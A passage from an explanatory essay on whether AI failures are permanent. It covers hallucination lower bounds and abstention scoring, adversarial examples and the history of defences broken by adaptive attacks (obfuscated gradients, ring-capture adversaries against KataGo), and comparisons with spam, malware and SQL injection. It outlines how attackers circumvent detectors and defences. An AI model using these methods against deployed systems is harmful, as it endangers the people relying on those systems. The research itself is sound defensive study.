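where n is the number of training documents. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that, on average, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The third term is tiny when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If one drops a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, the corresponding term grows with n, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes empty for a large enough body of text.

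In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Any base model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. For unseen birthdays, the classifier can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and the model is therefore wrong nearly every time when generating text.

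For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive the bound

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. It again holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose there are 100 million birthday examples and 20% of them give a birthday seen only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate is 20% − 0.55% − 1.46%, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18% and 20.1%, which justifies their shorter statement that 20% of facts seen once means hallucinating on about 20%.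 With only 10,000 examples, the third term rises to 90%, so the bound falls below zero and gives no information about the error rate.

So the rate claim is true for this class of systems, although the floor depends on the training text. If a second document mentions someone's birthday, that fact no longer counts as seen once. Suzuki and colleagues let the amount of data grow without limit, which eventually makes new facts arbitrarily rare. But progress may be slow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, a constant fraction of the entities appear exactly once, even as the datasets grow. The bound also doesn't predict the exact error rate. When Miao and Kearns (2025) treated it as an equation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the coefficients varied significantly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they relied only on the qualitative relationship.

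### Where the floor stops applying

A developer can escape the bound by making the model less calibrated. Pretraining discourages this. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. But companies usually give the base model further training before releasing it as a chatbot. This post-training rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction of text. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned, despite their paper's title, against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

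The argument also covers only arbitrary facts. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason to get it wrong. Titles of published articles usually appear many times on the web, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often invented references. When a model summarises a document, a program could in principle check the summary against the document and discard false statements.

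Models also make mistakes in these areas for other reasons, some of which a better design can remove. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. They cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, every trigram model is wrong at least half the time, but a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid the error. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

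### Declining to answer

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This example refutes the claim that every possible language model must hallucinate, but the system is much less useful than a chatbot.

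Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point and one that abstains has none, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Giving a model a search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

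They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure should answer when t is 0.75, because its expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. It should abstain when t is 0.9, because answering would lose one point on average.

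A model that follows this rule perfectly can still hallucinate. If t is 0.9 and the model's confidence in each answer it gives is between 90% and 100%, up to 10% of those answers may be wrong. Raising t towards 1 makes errors rarer, but the model then answers fewer questions. Developers can use the scoring rule to choose how many errors to accept, which is more useful in practice than knowing that zero errors are possible.

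### The price of abstention

OpenAI published an example of this trade-off on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if only correct answers count. With a penalty of one point for each error, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that always abstained would score 0, higher than both. Even with abstention, the newer model's answers were unreliable, since 26 of every 48 were wrong. Still, its error rate is about a third of the older model's and its accuracy is almost the same, so most of the older model's errors were not necessary for its correct answers.

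Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, proves a limit on how many questions a system can answer without ever making an error, if it may reply "yes", "no" or "abstain". The proof uses two sets of questions that have no member in common and that no program can separate, meaning that no program that always finishes can say "yes" to everything in the first set and "no" to everything in the second. For example, given a consistent mathematical theory that includes enough arithmetic, the first set can be the statements the theory proves and the second the statements it disproves.

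If a program made no errors on these questions and abstained only on statements that the theory leaves open, its "yes" answers would include the whole first set and none of the second. The program would then separate the two sets, which is impossible. An error-free program must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles. A program could instead search through all possible proofs until it found a proof or disproof, but the search would never end for a statement that has neither. The limit disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, because a program can decide every statement in them.

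Imamura's theorem shows that abstention has a downside in principle, but not how large it is. Imamura states that the theorem gives no estimate of hallucination rates in practice. It gives no minimum rate of abstention either, since a program could memorise the answers to the likely questions and abstain on the rest. The theorem has little bearing on questions about birthdays or train times.

Bowen Xu makes the more practical objection that Suzuki and colleagues assume a closed world, in which future questions resemble the training data. In an open world, tasks are unbounded and the future may differ from the past. Bertrand Russell's example is a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. In Xu's view, a model can correct errors about facts in its training data, but errors of generalisation will always be possible. Xu also rejects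 abstention as a cure, because a system that declined every question outside its records would be little better than a database. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, for example, should work out 1 × 2. A second program that checked the answers would also have to generalise, so it would make mistakes too.

The multiplication example is weak because the system already has the rules that determine the answer, and could answer with high confidence while abstaining elsewhere. The point about checkers is stronger because deciding when to abstain is itself a prediction, and a change in the world can make a model wrong without lowering its confidence. Even so, this argument only shows that nobody can guarantee correct answers in an unbounded world. It doesn't establish a minimum hallucination rate above zero, and Bowen Xu accepts that hallucinations can become rare or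 negligible when tasks are sufficiently restricted.

### Measured rates in late 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The rate fell by about two thirds in one generation, so it does not seem to have reached a floor, though two data points cannot show whether progress is slowing.

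These percentages do not measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to cause hallucinations, and it expects error rates on the test to be much higher than in normal use.

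*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 results, includes abstentions in its figures for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time and was unsure 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

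Newer models do not always make fewer errors. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Because it also answered more questions, the increase in errors is not evidence that Anthropic had reached a limit. An error rate is hard to interpret without an abstention rate, because a developer can lower the error rate just by making the model answer less often.

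Measurement error makes a small floor even harder to detect. Forlini found that OpenAI changed Astra's published rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. The company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and how the test is run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not give the number of test items. With that much variation, this test could not distinguish a floor of 1% or 2% from zero.

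## What did repeated failed defences show about adversarial examples?

Measurements often cannot distinguish a small floor from zero, so people who call a failure permanent may point instead to a long run of repairs that did not work. Adversarial examples have had such a run since *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described them in image classifiers. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Many altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on different data, so the fault did not seem to come from one unlucky training run.

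Adversarial examples are very unlikely to turn up by accident. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. So from the beginning, the evidence concerned deliberate attacks and showed little about how often classifiers fail in ordinary use.

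### Defences that held until someone aimed at them

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

Early defenders tried to detect adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Against an attacker who knew about them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector was a digit classifier trained to put adversarial examples in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack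 method directly on the defended classifier, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

The 98.5% came from a static test, which uses a fixed collection of attacks. The collection contains only the examples that one search method produces, and a detector can learn the patterns specific to that method. Many other inputs would also fool the classifier, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, searches for those that fool the detector too. The static test's residual rate was therefore accurate only for attackers who didn't know about the defence.

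A test can also mislead because the attack is broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding a rounding step or random changes to the image. The usual attack relies on the gradient, so it failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the rounding step when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the random changes. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the seven, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack.

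They also listed signs that an attack is broken. For instance, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace the whole picture. If a defence appears to stop even this attacker, it has only interfered with the search for an image that fools the model.

Almost no defenders tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, using only well-known tools. Many defenders had reused an attack designed for an older defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Defenders also had little to gain from breaking a defence they had just built, though Tramèr and colleagues attributed the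 weak testing to the defenders' methods.

The failure of all thirteen defences is good evidence that few defences of that period worked, but weak evidence that none could work. If one published defence in ten were sound, thirteen chosen at random would still all fail about 25% of the time. If one in five were sound, the chance would be 5.5%. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, but found afterwards that some failed in similar ways, so there were fewer than thirteen independent trials. They said they were not claiming that the underlying techniques had no merit.

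### Geometry

To judge whether further defences would also fail, we need to know why adversarial examples exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes them to the linear nature of neural networks. A linear function adds up weighted pixel values, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can produce a large change in the total. If this is the whole cause, a less linear design might remove the failure.

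Other researchers looked for a cause that no design could remove. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task in which a model must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that any model with some errors on the inner sphere must have errors close to most of its points. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

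Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet the researchers found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

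But the theorem applies only if the model makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose design suited this artificial task. When trained on one million examples, it still had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was about 10^-20. When trained on about 50 million, it learned a perfect boundary and had none.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers perfectly accurate classifiers too. It treats an image as a list of values between 0 and 1. Take any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

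1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the density of the class's images at their densest point, relative to an even spread over all possible images. With an even spread, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. A distance of 1 is very short, since CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 values and two of them can be up to 55 apart.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread. Suppose a class consisted of all images whose values lie in the lower half of their range. U would then be 2^3072, or about 10^925, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18. A change of that size is like moving every value by a third of its full range, which would be obvious to a viewer.

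Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They found that CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged handwritten digits with about the same number of pixel values, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size. They also mention that a classifier could avoid the theorem's limit by answering "don't know" for most possible images. An attacker could then alter images to get that answer, which would make the classifier less useful but not wrong.

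Later theory has not settled whether adversarial examples are inevitable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that they are not if each class occupies a small enough region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a similar theorem about spheres "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

### Accuracy and fragile clues

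Another possibility is that robust classifiers exist but are less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an invented task with two labels in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and that the attacker cannot usefully change. It also has many weak clues that together are almost always right, but the attacker can reverse them by changing each one slightly.

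The strong clue is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can fail on at most a fifth of these, so when the clues disagree it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. If an attacker reverses the weak clues on the other 95% of inputs, these look exactly like the inputs on which the strong clue was wrong. The classifier therefore gets at most 20% of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is four points less accurate on ordinary inputs, but its accuracy stays at 95% under attack.

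In the notation for floors, this floor rises steeply as the required usefulness u approaches perfection. Collecting more data won't lower it, but only if real images have the same structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they don't. In standard test sets, images of different classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, which would mean that it comes from current training methods.

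Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for fragile clues in real photographs. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, such as a dog for a cat, and then relabelled it to match the mistake. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, but a new network trained on it learned to classify unaltered photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class, even though people cannot see them.

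This also explains why one altered image fools many networks, since they all learn the same useful patterns. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the patterns that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. Their results support the claim that a network trained only for accuracy will use every helpful pattern, including fragile ones, and will remain vulnerable until developers discourage this. They accept that adversarial examples may have other causes too.

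People easily recognise most of these images. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) counts this as evidence against the idea that no robust classifier exists, since humans seem robust and make few errors. If S includes human brains, any floor on the errors these small changes cause must be fairly low. Tsipras and colleagues reply that humans are less accurate than the best models on some tests, perhaps because they ignore the fragile patterns. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because an attacker can calculate a network's gradient but not a person's.

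### What improved

One early defence survived in a stronger form. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. More precisely, it looks for network weights θ that minimise

the average over training images of max loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where x is the image, y its correct label, and the maximum is over all changes δ that the attacker may make. Goodfellow and colleagues used a fast one-step attack to approximate the maximum, and attackers soon beat their networks by taking several steps. Madry and colleagues then trained against attacks with many steps.

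Their network was among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, and its published results held up. It still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Networks without this training usually score near zero under such attacks. However, training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others.

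By 2024 the best robust accuracy at about the same limit was 73.71%, according to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. That improvement is large enough to show that some defences work. But the same network was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 ranked networks for this test, none published after 2024. Either progress has become difficult or researchers have moved on to other problems, and the ranking doesn't show which. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading network's accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack designed for it cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without the add-on.

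Such reversals cannot happen to a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack of a stated size will work. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets the classifier vote on them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label stays the same if the attacker moves the image by less than the certified radius

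R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the image, with every losing vote beyond it. The attacker has to move the image all the way to this boundary before half the copies cross it.

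For an image with such a certificate, the existence claim is false within the radius, whatever attacks people invent later. No number of failed attacks could establish that. But the program estimates p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but it also obscures the image, which makes the votes less certain. The label may also be incorrect, since the certificate only guarantees that an attacker can't change it within the radius.

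### The estimated human ceiling

The network that scored 73.71% came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from both. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The best network used over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extrapolates to up to a billion times as much computation.

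To find out where the last 10% came from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. They labelled about 64% of these correctly. If people also labelled correctly every image that the network did, human accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that they no longer showed the object in the label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

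Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Much of the apparent error floor therefore came from marking answers against labels that no longer fitted the images. Blurred photographs similarly inflated an estimate of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only three people, all researchers on the project, and the attacker designed the images to fool the network, not them. Still, the study gives a good reason not to expect 100% on this test, and it shows that even the best network was well below human performance.

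### Go programs

With images, it is hard to separate a model's weaknesses from the vagueness of the task. Go avoids this problem because it has exact rules and a clear winner. A Go program does not have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, and because the game is finite, there is a perfect way to play that no opponent can exploit. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to protect one of these programs, KataGo. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo fails to notice this danger, which people can easily learn to avoid.

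KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, and it then never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, and it won 92% of games. Another adversary won 91% by exploiting a completely different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

The researchers then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat almost every attack it had seen. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Examining more positions did not protect the program from every adversary, since the one from the last round still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536.

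Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary beat it in 78% of games, again using rings. This result rules out convolution as the only cause and leaves training by self-play as a plausible one.

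All three defences failed against new attacks, even though a perfect defence must exist in Go. Defences can therefore fail repeatedly even when the failure rate could be reduced to zero. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a program fully. They expect that robust Go programs, if they are possible, will need significant design changes.

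### The attacker claim and the design claim

The record strongly supports the attacker claim for image classifiers when the attacker has a copy of the model. The best network on RobustBench still fails on about 26% of test images after small changes to them, and an attacker who is free to choose the image can pick one of those. The support is weaker for attackers with less access or less computing power. In Go, defences that did not stop attacks still made some of them require more computing power or succeed less reliably.

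The evidence also supports the design claim, but it does not show which part of the design is responsible. Nearly all the failed defences protected neural networks trained on examples in much the same way, so they tested many variations on one approach. Human vision, the perfect solution to the spheres task and the experiments with rebuilt training images all suggest that a different approach could do better, but none of them provides a classifier that resists attack and is as accurate as an ordinary one on real photographs.

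None of these researchers formally declared the problem permanent. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet found a complete solution, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues called the problem "still unsolved". Bartoldson's group concluded that perfect robustness is impossible on the CIFAR-10 test, but they proposed removing invalid images from the test and recommended better training algorithms and network designs for the remaining failures.

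## Which software threats were managed, and which were removed?

Researchers have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers for little more than a decade. Other software threats have a longer history, and their outcomes have varied. Nobody has found a way to eliminate spam or malware, and mail providers and security companies keep working to hold both at a tolerable level. SQL injection and memory errors also survived years of patching, but they became rare where developers adopted designs that excluded them.

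### Spam

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved", as CBS News reported in *Gates*. He wanted each email to come with some proof about its sender. The sender might solve a puzzle that only a person can solve, or the sender's computer might do a calculation that takes little computing time for a few messages but a great deal for millions. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* adds that he also hoped for a system of tiny payments for email.

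A Microsoft spokesman made a weaker promise, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", according to Datamation. At the time, one filtering company put spam at about 60% of email. The stronger promise failed, as anyone could see by opening an inbox, according to a security executive quoted by CRN. Cluley, in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, later cited Microsoft reports that spam had reached 97% of all email. The weaker promise did better, since Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* observed that people with modern filters saw much less spam, although it still consumed huge amounts of bandwidth and storage. Whether the problem had grown or shrunk therefore depended on whether one counted spam sent or spam seen.

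Microsoft had been working on filters all along. A year after the speech, InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast* listed a filter called SmartScreen, a sender-checking scheme called Sender ID, and more than 100,000 trap accounts Microsoft had set up to attract and study spam.

Many filters of the period were statistical, meaning they counted how often each word appeared in known spam and in wanted mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "pharmacy" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail. The odds that a message containing it is spam are then 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the message also contains a word that is ten times as common in wanted mail as in spam, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. This calculation treats the words as independent, which is only roughly true. Such a filter needs no handwritten rules, and it can adjust as users report new spam. But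 a spammer can lower the odds it calculates by padding a message with ordinary words. By 2006 spammers were also varying their text at random and putting their advertisements into images, which gave the filter no words to count.

A filter that blocks 99.9% of spam and passes 99.9% of wanted mail still makes many mistakes at this scale. If 60% of a million messages are spam, it lets 600 spam messages through and blocks 400 wanted ones, so spam makes up 0.15% of what reaches the inbox. If 97% are spam, the same filter lets 970 through and blocks 30 wanted messages, so spam makes up about 3%. An accuracy figure also means little without the share of spam, since a program that blocked every message would be 97% accurate on the second batch. The provider can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more wanted mail.

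In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured what a spammer earns. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely). Some of these computers relay the operator's instructions to the others. The researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in some of the spam so that recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm tried to send almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages, and 28 recipients reached the purchase page. The researchers counted these visits as sales, a rate of one per 12.4 million messages.

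The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. A seller working on commission would have kept about half of that. Hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million messages, so such a seller could have hired them profitably only if the price were about twenty times lower. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, and scaling the revenue up to the whole botnet gives about $9,500 for each day the campaign was active, or $3.5 million a year. These estimates rest on 28 sales in one campaign, and the researchers warned against applying them to other campaigns.

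With margins this thin, a defence can succeed without stopping nearly all spam. A filter that stops half of the remaining spam halves the spammer's revenue but leaves costs unchanged, so at some point the campaign is no longer profitable. But sending is so cheap that spammers can respond by sending more or by changing their methods. Kanich and colleagues describe several rounds of this, in which spammers responded to blacklists of spamming computers by building botnets, and to text filters by making every message different. During the study, 81% of the infected computers that reported deliveries appeared on one blacklist at some point. Those that were listed only after receiving their instructions were typically added about an hour and a half later.

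Botnets also undermined the calculation that Gates had proposed. If each message had required ten seconds of computing, the pharmacy campaign would have kept about 1,550 computers busy for the full 26 days. Renting that many would be a serious expense for a spammer, but botnet operators use other people's computers without paying for them.

Sender authentication deals with a narrower problem. The owner of an internet domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or a key for checking the digital signature on each message. A receiving server can then recognise mail that falsely uses the bank's domain without judging its content. But a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, or send mail from a real account on an infected computer. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, and a provider still has to decide whether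 the recipient wants it. For this reason, authentication did little in its first years to reduce the total volume of spam.

### Malware

A virus is a harmful program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. The argument resembles the one for the halting problem. For any detector D, someone could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects another file only if D answers "not a virus", so D's answer about that program is always wrong.

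Under the proof, the designer can still choose which kind of error the detector D makes. If D calls Cohen's program a virus, it raises a false alarm about a program that nobody needs, and no infection follows. In practice, as Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, antivirus vendors balance false alarms that annoy customers against missed viruses. Cohen suggested accepting some misses and many false alarms to catch a large number of viruses.

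Cohen also described the contest between attackers and defenders. A virus is easy to detect once someone has studied it. If its first line is always 1234567, a scanner can block files that begin with that line. The attacker then changes the line to 123456, and the scanner misses it. Early antivirus products worked much like Cohen's scanner, searching files for signatures, which are fragments of known malware. Cohen showed that a virus could also insert random statements into each copy of itself. No program can always tell whether two such variants do the same thing.

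Current products do much better than one might expect from the proof. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. With an internet connection, scanning alone detected an average of 96.8% of the files. The testers then ran the files each scanner had missed, so the product could react to what they did. This raised average protection to 99.79%, cutting the average number of infections from about 320 to 21.

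The products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on a set of clean files. The product with 54 also had the second-worst protection, while one with 2 blocked 99.97% of the malware. So although any single detector must trade misses against false alarms, the weaker products had much room to reduce both.

This was a static test, like the fixed collections of altered images once used to test defenses against adversarial examples. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware in early February and chose samples that were already common, so the test did not measure protection against an attacker who writes a new program and checks it against the product first. Security companies try to make such preparation harder by keeping part of their detection system on their own servers, where malware authors cannot easily study it.

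Even at the measured rate of 0.21%, a company whose staff open 1,000 such files a year has an 88% chance of at least one infection, assuming each file's chance of getting through is independent. The company therefore needs some protection that still works after the scanner fails.

Limited permissions provide some of that protection. Cohen (1984) concluded that a practical system can potentially resist viral attack only if it limits sharing and how far information can spread from one user to the next. Modern phones apply a similar idea by giving each app its own storage and requiring the user's permission before it uses the camera or the contact list. A malicious app can still do harm with the access it receives, but it cannot rewrite other apps unless it exploits a flaw in the operating system.

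Code signing controls which programs may run. A publisher attaches a digital signature to a program, and the operating system can refuse any program that lacks a valid signature or has changed since it was signed. As with email, the signature identifies the source but does not show that the source is honest. A criminal who steals a publisher's signing key can also use it to sign malware.

Behavioural detection watches what a program does as it runs. Cohen doubted that it could ever be exact. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, may legitimately rewrite other programs, including itself, and whether it spreads an infection can depend on the input. Evans replies that there is "no theoretical reason" why behavioural detectors could not be perfect, provided that someone defines malicious behaviour precisely enough. Cohen and Evans describe different tasks, since blocking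 every attempt to alter a program file is much easier than blocking only the unwanted ones. Evans gives the example of software that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose.

A company can also plan for breach by assuming that some malware will run and preparing to recover. Cohen's paper describes an early version of this, in which an administrator deletes every file written after a given date. This removes any virus that started after that date without anyone having to work out which files contain it, but it also destroys good work. Restoring a backup has much the same effect. Cohen noted that a running virus can reinfect files as fast as someone cleans them, and suggested isolating a few users at a time while cleaning their files.

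### SQL injection

In SQL injection, a visitor attacks a web page by typing a fragment of SQL into it. Parameterised queries stop the attack by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command. The page sends the command with a placeholder, for example a request for all customers whose name equals "?", and the database works out the command's structure without using the name. It then compares the name with the ones it has stored, whatever characters the name contains.

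This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so inventing a new attack string doesn't help the attacker. But it covers only the queries where programmers use it. A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a person's name, but not for a table or column name, so a program that lets users choose a column has to check the choice another way, such as against a fixed list.

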